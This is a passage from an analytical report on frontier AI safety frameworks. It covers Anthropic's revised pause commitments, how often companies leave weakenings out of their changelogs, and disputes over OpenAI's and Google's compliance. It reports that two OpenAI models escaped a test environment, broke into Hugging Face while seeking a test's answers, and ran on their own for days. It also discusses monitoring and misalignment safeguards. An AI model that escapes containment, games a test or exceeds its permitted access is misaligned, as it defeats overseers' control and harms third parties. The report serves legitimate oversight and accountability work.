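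Someone who read only the table would probably think Anthropic had promised more than it had. Under automated research, Anthropic writes "We will" above a list of projects, which would normally put them on the top rung of the obligation ladder, and a footnote calls the company's column a summary of "commitments". But the introduction describes the same plans as ones "we expect to achieve", and several of them come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

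### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what is left of the pause commitment, in the form of two promises to delay. The first applies only if Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

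The delay can therefore end either when Anthropic makes the strong argument or when a competitor catches up. In the second case, Anthropic could proceed with the model it had been holding back, even though the model had become no safer.

The other promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Under a further clause, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

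The clauses in the appendix don't require a delay in the situation Anthropic says it is most worried about, where several companies are close to the frontier and one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. The clauses also don't require a delay when Anthropic can't tell what the other companies are doing, which it expects to happen often.

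"Highly capable" also refers only to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a novel biological weapon, but could not greatly accelerate AI research, would not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic would still be committed to providing the protections in its own column of the table, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't provide them.

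The appendix began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that the company based this partly on what it expected from future models. The first promise covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its first condition may already hold. The condition about competitors probably doesn't, because OpenAI is also at the frontier and Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI won't soon have such a model.

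Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security. Version 3.1 of the policy had added a sentence saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He also writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is firmer than the current policy's wording on stopping, but it appears in an essay, which has no amendment procedure.

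### Goals that are "not hard commitments"

Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so missing one does not break the policy. It makes a firmer promise to maintain a Roadmap, report whether it achieved each goal, and discuss failures and changes in its Risk Reports.

Anthropic can also change the goals. It says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid missing a target by lowering it first. But "strive" only commits Anthropic to trying, and "simply" would let it lower a goal whenever it had an additional reason.

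In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, the method had to do at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The page keeps the original wording and target date, so outsiders can check that Anthropic didn't quietly make the goal easier, but Anthropic itself ran the comparison and graded the result.

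When Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Regulators call this kind of rule "comply or explain". Anthropic can change its safeguards as long as it reports noteworthy changes, though it says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

### Anthropic's reasons

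Anthropic defended version 3.0 mainly by citing the collective-action problem, but also said it had difficulty telling whether models had crossed a threshold. Two other reasons relate more directly to the timing of the change.

One was politics. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by the time models became dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards. Instead, it writes, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little headway at the US federal level.

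The other was feasibility. RAND describes its highest security standard, intended to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A company that promises to pause until it reaches such a standard may have promised to pause indefinitely. Anthropic says it could have solved this by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to change the promise openly before having to keep it.

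This is a good argument against promising the impossible. It is less persuasive against the training pause in version 2.2, which depended on a standard that Anthropic had already met at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic could have kept a commitment to pause training if it failed to maintain that standard, and dropped only the promises it thought it couldn't keep.

Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could have forced it to pause. The November determination offers some support for this, since Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold at a time when the announcement probably didn't require it to stop anything.

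### How outsiders judged the change

GovAI's reviewers first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive after studying it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, falling behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used its competitor clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. It could also drop the promise and explain why. The reviewers prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

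They also argue that the old promise was weaker than it seemed, because the competitor clause already made it conditional. On their account, Anthropic has reversed the default. It used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic then keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the strict ones it would have kept under the old policy.

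GovAI still worries that other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old policy, and he doesn't argue that the company should pause just because it once said it would. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that having a good reason doesn't undo the harm. In his view, the new policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and Anthropic should say that it is "intending"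 to do things.

His strongest evidence is what Anthropic's employees said about the earlier versions. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. When a critic complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Semafor reports that a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

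Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that the first policy and many staff made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were, which he calls poor judgement. Thomas also says that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely visible to staff in January 2025. When Anthropic published version 2.2 four months later, it still called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. That accurately described the rules, since the board hadn't yet approved any change. But many employees, unlike the public, could have known that the rules might soon become weaker.

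Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep going almost regardless of which safeguards were available, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay announced in November is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, but it is arguably too short to be conclusive.

### Meta's change for high-risk models

Meta weakened a comparable promise in April 2026. Under version 1.1 of its framework, the response to a model with High risk was "Do not release". In version 2 it became "Deploy with mitigations". The changelog states both phrases, so readers can see the change without comparing the two versions.

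The two phrases differ less in practice than they appear to. Even under the old version, Meta was supposed to apply safeguards that reduced the risk to a moderate level, after which it could presumably have released the model. The new version makes that route explicit and adds the conditions that the safeguards be "defined, implemented and validated" and that Meta have strong additional evidence that they can withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu counts the change as a weakening but notes that it also strengthens the commitment in some respects.

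Meta gave up a simple default against releasing High-risk models. When the framework said "Do not release", an outsider who saw Meta release one would have had good reason to ask for an explanation. The replacement wording, "Deploy with mitigations", makes such a release expected, so the argument moves to whether the safeguards were good enough, and Meta has most of the evidence on that.

### Whether a weaker promise can be more useful

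A plainly stated weak promise is more useful to people who have to plan around it than a stronger one the company probably won't keep. Someone choosing whether to work at Anthropic, or a legislator deciding whether voluntary measures are enough, needs to know what the company will probably do. If they count on a pause that the company is likely to abandon, they may take the job or postpone the law for a bad reason. With version 3.0, they can at least see that Anthropic might continue development while a competitor is careless.

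A strong promise can change what a company does even if the company is free to withdraw it. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. Withdrawing the promise also brought bad headlines and lost Anthropic some trust. GovAI expects that a company admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would attract much less attention than one breaking its promise to pause. Missing a Roadmap goal would probably attract even less.

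A strong promise is most harmful when insiders expect the company to revise it and outsiders don't, because the company then gets credit for restraint it may never exercise. A weak promise avoids this only if the company consistently describes it as weak, so it matters that Anthropic writes "We will" above goals it doesn't consider binding.

GovAI's three options don't include a promise that the company can withdraw only slowly. Anthropic could delay any weakening of its policy until sixty days after publication, and not apply it to models already in training. It could still respond to competitors, but it couldn't change a rule to suit a release planned for the following week. It could also require the Trust's approval for such changes instead of only consulting it. Anthropic already requires that approval when it relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify a decision, and rewriting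 the policy because of competitors is similar.

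## Measuring what changes between versions

Outsiders can object to a weaker commitment only if they notice the change. Few people will compare two versions of a framework line by line, especially when the new one is 44 pages long and has a different title, as Meta's does. Most readers will rely on the company's own published account of what changed.

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened some commitments without clear justification. They accept that a company may have learned its original promise was badly calibrated, or changed what it publishes without changing what it does. But outsiders can't easily tell these cases from a real weakening unless the company logs its changes and gives reasons. Zhu extended the comparison to seven companies and measured how much of each revision a reader could learn about from the company's own account.

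### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu gathered the published frameworks of twelve developers, along with companion documents and every account of their revisions. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of these pairs. Five of the remaining pairs came with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

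For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that deals with the same thing. Moving a commitment to another section, or rewording it at the same strength, doesn't count as a material change. Altering any of these six dimensions does:

- the scope of the commitment, such as the models or dangers it covers
- the threshold or trigger that brings it into effect
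- the actor, including whether an outside party takes part
- the strength of the obligation, measured on the obligation ladder
- how much the company discloses
- the consequence that follows from a result

Zhu then recorded whether the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and listed new commitments separately as additions. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

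The last step was to check whether each change was "announced", meaning that someone who read only the revision account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's relaxation of its rule on releasing High-risk models counts as announced because its changelog gives both the old and the new wording. A company can also announce a whole class of changes at once if it states the direction.

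A change is "partly announced" if the company names the commitment or its class but leaves out the direction or the substance. When Microsoft doubled the interval between its discussions of the framework, its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would know where to look, but might guess that the discussions had become more frequent. A change is "silent" if the company published an account of its changes that doesn't identify this one, even as part of a class.

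### The silent revision rate

Zhu combines these codes into a silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the revision account does not identify. It comes in two forms, because a partly announced change could reasonably count either way:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 57% (24/42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24% (10/42).

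OpenAI described the revision in a changelog of twelve items. Some are blunt, such as the one beginning "Deprioritize safety drills", but the changelog omits the removal of a 2023 promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. The nearest replacement for that promise is the discretionary clause on outside testing. The changelog also omits a new footnote about models that OpenAI derives, for example by fine-tuning, from an existing model below the High threshold. These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. At the time, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was "incomplete".

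OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised what had become stricter, promising "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. Zhu found that, of the 32 existing commitments OpenAI materially changed, it strengthened two and weakened or removed thirty. OpenAI also added ten commitments, so the announcement could still be accurate about safeguards, but it would have given readers a poor idea of the revision as a whole.

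Zhu's standard for an announced change can be generous. Zhu counts OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, as an announced weakening because of item 11 in the changelog. There, OpenAI wrote that it would "outline our approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company released a dangerous system. Someone who read only that item would probably expect OpenAI to keep its safeguards unchanged, so "partly announced" seems more accurate.

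### Results for eight revisions

Zhu could calculate the rate for eight of the twelve traced revisions. The other four were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Form of account | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
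| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The eight revisions contain 392 material changes. The strict rate is 64% (252 changes) and the lenient rate is 30% (118 changes). The rates differ because, for about a third of all changes, the company pointed to the right part of the framework but did not explain what had changed there.

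These figures leave out xAI's 88 material changes, because Zhu treats the rate as undefined when there is no account to check. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. That is probably the more realistic count for anyone trying to keep up with xAI's framework.

### Redlines, changelogs, announcements and no account

Across all nineteen pairs of versions, companies published five redlines, six itemised changelogs and four prose announcements, and xAI's four revisions had nothing.

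Only Anthropic publishes redlines, which can show changes that its summaries leave out. On its website, Anthropic described two clarifications in the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, neither of which "significantly change the substance of the policy", and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu traced this revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marks all five, but Anthropic fully announced only three in its two written summaries. Neither summary mentions a change to the comparison that determines when a Risk Report has to cover an internal model.

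Readers of a redline still have to work out which changes matter. This one marks fifteen passages, six of them purely editorial, and doesn't distinguish a new date from a weaker promise. Zhu gives every redlined revision a silent rate of zero, which is right for a patient reader with some expertise but too low for most others.

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes fail the strict test. For example, Anthropic did not mention in that explanation that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It announced how often Risk Reports would appear, but not that the reports replaced a rule requiring tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

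Readers can also learn different things about a new version depending on which page they open. Anthropic's website describes three changes in version 2.1 but doesn't mention that the company had dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. Anthropic discussed that change in a document linked from the page. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped promise after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without publicly defining the next level.

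The strict rate is 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for prose, as one might expect if an itemised changelog reveals more. But only three of the eight accounts are prose, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu tried all 56 ways of choosing which three revisions to label as prose, and 13% of them produced a gap at least as large.

Length helps even less. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest rate of all. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more, since companies that listed more items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). With only eight revisions, this is weak evidence, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of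 changes they had to cover.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) tells readers to expect "significant changes" as the company's models improve, but readers have to find every change themselves. The June 2026 revision alone contained 44 material changes.

### Which changes companies announce

Companies mostly loosened the commitments they changed. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes other than additions (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Weakening was in the majority in nine revisions. The exceptions were Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and a small xAI revision with only four such changes.

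The 75% share of weakenings doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became, or show that they became weaker overall. Zhu counts a removed commitment as a weakening but doesn't count a new one as a strengthening, and companies added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. If additions are included in the total, weakenings make up about 48% of material changes. But this figure can also mislead, because a new commitment may say only that the company "may" do something. The rule for mixed changes also raises the 75% share slightly, since it falls to 70% without them.

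Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those contain only two or four strengthenings. Google DeepMind's record is the most lopsided. Over two revisions, it fully announced 11 of the 17 commitments it strengthened and none of the 23 it weakened or removed. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, called that version "our most comprehensive approach yet" and concentrated on new protections against manipulation and misaligned models.

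The difference disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent. So companies were about as likely to say nothing about a strengthening as about a weakening. But with weakenings, they more often mentioned the subject without saying which way it had changed, as Microsoft did with its "update cadence".

Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations for the gaps in changelogs. The first is specialisation. The people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and miss individual commitments that changed within each theme. This would explain gaps in general, but not why changelogs cover weakenings less well. The second is that organisations display their formal commitments to outsiders and are quieter about departures from them, which fits the pattern better.

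An announcement's silence about a weaker commitment does not show an intent to hide it, and Zhu doesn't claim that it does. The staff who write announcements may just be most enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. The lenient result also fits poorly with concealment, since a company trying to hide a weaker commitment would presumably avoid mentioning the subject.

### Replaced files and withdrawn versions

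An account of a revision doesn't help readers who don't know the revision happened. Zhu found nine cases, at seven companies, in which a company replaced its framework file without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname. But two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the organisations it credited with helping to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged this edit immaterial because the filter didn't change.

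Only Meta's March 2025 replacement changed any commitments. It narrowed the framework's scope and changed the trigger for withholding a model. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", but the replacement referred to "a threat scenario" instead. The effect is unclear. The trigger could be easier to meet because Meta no longer had to connect the model's help to the catastrophe itself, but help with a route to catastrophe that Meta hadn't identified might no longer count.

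Meta's changelog omits the replacement. It lists the original version of February 2025 and then the revision of April 2026, but it gives the old definition of frontier AI in the replacement file's wording, as models "that exceed" the most advanced ones. Someone relying on the changelog would not learn that the framework's scope was once broader. Zhu recovered the original from a copy kept by the Internet Archive.

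Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework presents nearly the opposite problem, since readers can see a list of changes but not the earlier texts. Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025 to meet California's new law, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The changelog covers four versions up to July 2026, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer available on the portal that hosts the document. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic reported revising its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier text, outsiders can't tell whether it raised or lowered them. When it introduced the framework, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but outsiders can't easily check this while the old versions are missing.

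The missing versions also affect Zhu's results. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer included a commitment to plan security audits. Zhu found a similar commitment in the July 2026 compliance framework and so counted the original as relocated. But version 3.0 took effect in February, and the compliance framework then in force is one of the withdrawn texts. The commitment may have moved straight from one document to the other, or Anthropic may have had no such public commitment for several months.

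### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu designed the coding rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis about the result, so independent checks are very important. Language models carried out all the checks. A Claude model assisted with the first round of coding and repeated it three times, and new instances of it recoded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

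No one other than Zhu coded anything independently. The models could all make the same errors, which wouldn't show up as disagreement between them. Anthropic also made all of the models, and its revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the main result. Zhu has published the texts, quotations and codes, so anyone could repeat the work with human coders.

The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and what had happened to the commitment. They scored at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, as with OpenAI's competitor clause. These disagreements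 made little difference to the total, since the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed commitments, mostly because Zhu moved changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The number of changes that companies left out completely therefore depends heavily on how specific a vague sentence must be to count as identifying a class of commitments.

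Both rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. Suppose a company weakens six commitments in its security section and announces one of them. If each commitment counts as a change, five of the six changes are silent. If the section counts as one change and one announcement covers it, nothing is silent. When Zhu recalculated the rates by section in this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The strict rate was 58% when a section counted as silent only if more than half of its changes were.

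Zhu also counts every material change equally, so Microsoft's longer gap between discussions has the same weight as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, which Zhu classes as silent in the 2024 revision. A company could therefore have a low rate of silent changes and still fail to disclose the one that outsiders would most want to know about. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it isn't clear whether AI companies are unusually bad at reporting their revisions.

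## Disputes over whether a company followed its framework

A company can also loosen a commitment by reading it narrowly rather than revising it. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of doing this with a safeguard that its framework seemed to require for a new coding model.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

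A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several requirements under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The disputed one, which cites Appendix C.2 of the framework, calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in any "large-scale internal deployment". In such a deployment, a misaligned model that is good at hacking might get around OpenAI's own controls.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of deploying the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also considered this a breach of state law, which could lead to fines. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

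OpenAI had defended itself in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

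Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the defence in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026). He wrote that "This was not ambiguous" and that he believed OpenAI had violated its framework. According to Mowshowitz, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into it further and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Adler also thought the language was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed with them and complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

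### Which reading fits the text

The requirement appears in a table with separate columns for capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards OpenAI requires. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both capabilities might bypass the company's technical controls and so compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The safeguard column doesn't mention autonomy. Its only condition is that the internal deployment be "large-scale", and OpenAI does not seem to have argued that its use of the model was too small to count.

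OpenAI's reading has some support in the title it gave the last column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the column beside it. If that risk arises only when a model is also autonomous, the safeguard would do little good for a model that isn't.

But two other passages favour the critics. OpenAI has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any area the company tracks. That entry would already cover an autonomous model with High cyber capability, so on OpenAI's reading the cyber requirement adds little, and it is hard to see why the company attached it to cybersecurity but not to biology. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy entry is only a "potential response" and covers only a report, not the safeguards themselves.

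The other passage is Appendix C.2, which the requirement cites. It lists several claims a company could use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and the first is that the model lacks "Autonomous Capability". If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement.

The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. Ten months before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards, which supports the critics' reading. But that was a passing remark, not an attempt to settle what role autonomy plays.

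The appendix also narrows the practical difference between the readings. On either one, OpenAI could avoid adding safeguards to a model that really lacked autonomy. The critics' reading would require OpenAI to show through evaluations that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the relevant way, whereas OpenAI's own reading would let it go ahead as long as it had no good evidence that the model was autonomous.

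OpenAI could not have met the stricter test at the time. It wrote in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It also conceded that its internal monitoring, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI had done, so the dispute is mainly over what it had promised.

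### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on its own reading of the framework, OpenAI had to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack. But one of the two ways a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". A model that can do that already nearly meets the definition of long-range autonomy.

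OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this kind of automation, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI might answer that a real attack takes longer than its tests and can involve deceiving people as well as breaking into computers. It could also point out that a model may qualify as High in the other way, by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

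The proxy tests don't settle the question. One that OpenAI named is TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on a version of this test, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no threshold for autonomy, so readers can't tell why 77.3% was reassuring or what score would have been worrying. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested the model and saw it find new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

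Mowshowitz argues that if a company can't rule out that a model has a High level of autonomy, it must treat the model as High. OpenAI had applied this rule to the model's cyber capability. But the framework has no High level for autonomy, which OpenAI lists as a subject for further research, so the argument is stronger evidence that OpenAI was inconsistent than that it broke a written rule. The Midas Project argued more simply that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before it released the model.

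### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In February, OpenAI promised to make the intended meaning of the disputed sentence "more explicit in future versions" of its framework. It does not seem to have published a new version since, and it was still using the same text when it rated Astra as Critical in September.

OpenAI kept applying its narrower reading. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, it again wrote that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy that would make internal deployment dangerous. It again cited TerminalBench, but added that staff had seen the model struggle to stay coherent and hold on to a goal. Those observations are more relevant than the benchmark, though outsiders can't examine them. The OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which the company now uses for its legal obligations in California, does not repeat the disputed requirement in its sections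 on risk tiers and safety mitigations.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. They escaped from a test environment and reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". The February defence would be much harder to use for these models because their autonomy was no longer in serious doubt.

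OpenAI did change its practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other model use involving tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a requirement for strong internal safeguards can be expensive to meet.

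### Whether the July models were Critical

The Hugging Face breach started a second argument about wording, because a Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development. Johnston told Nolan that a "plain reading" put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought this might require a model to demonstrate an attack on the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

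A single break-in could hardly satisfy that route, which also requires success against "many" well-defended systems. The incident better fits the other route, a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and found their own way to Hugging Face. OpenAI has not defined these terms, so it is unclear whether the models' strategy was novel or whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

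OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Its later decision on Astra did not resolve those questions either, because in August OpenAI described the evidence about Astra as separate from the breach.

### Google's Deep Think update

A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked the company whether it had published any.

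A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users had access to it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it.

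The word "meaningful" could refer to any ability that users would notice, or only to abilities relevant to the dangers in the framework. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and solving more of them does not show that a model has become better at helping people build weapons. On the narrower reading, Google could call the improvement impressive but not meaningful. However, it would be difficult to know whether dangerous capabilities had improved without testing for them, so the narrower reading works poorly as a rule for deciding when to run those tests.

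The critics' argument is stronger on the second half of the clause, because "or" makes a material increase in performance sufficient by itself. The score rose by more than 50 percentage points. Part of that increase may come from comparing a mode that thinks for longer with an ordinary model, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Google could also argue that "performance" means performance across many tests. Even so, an ordinary reader would probably call the increase material.

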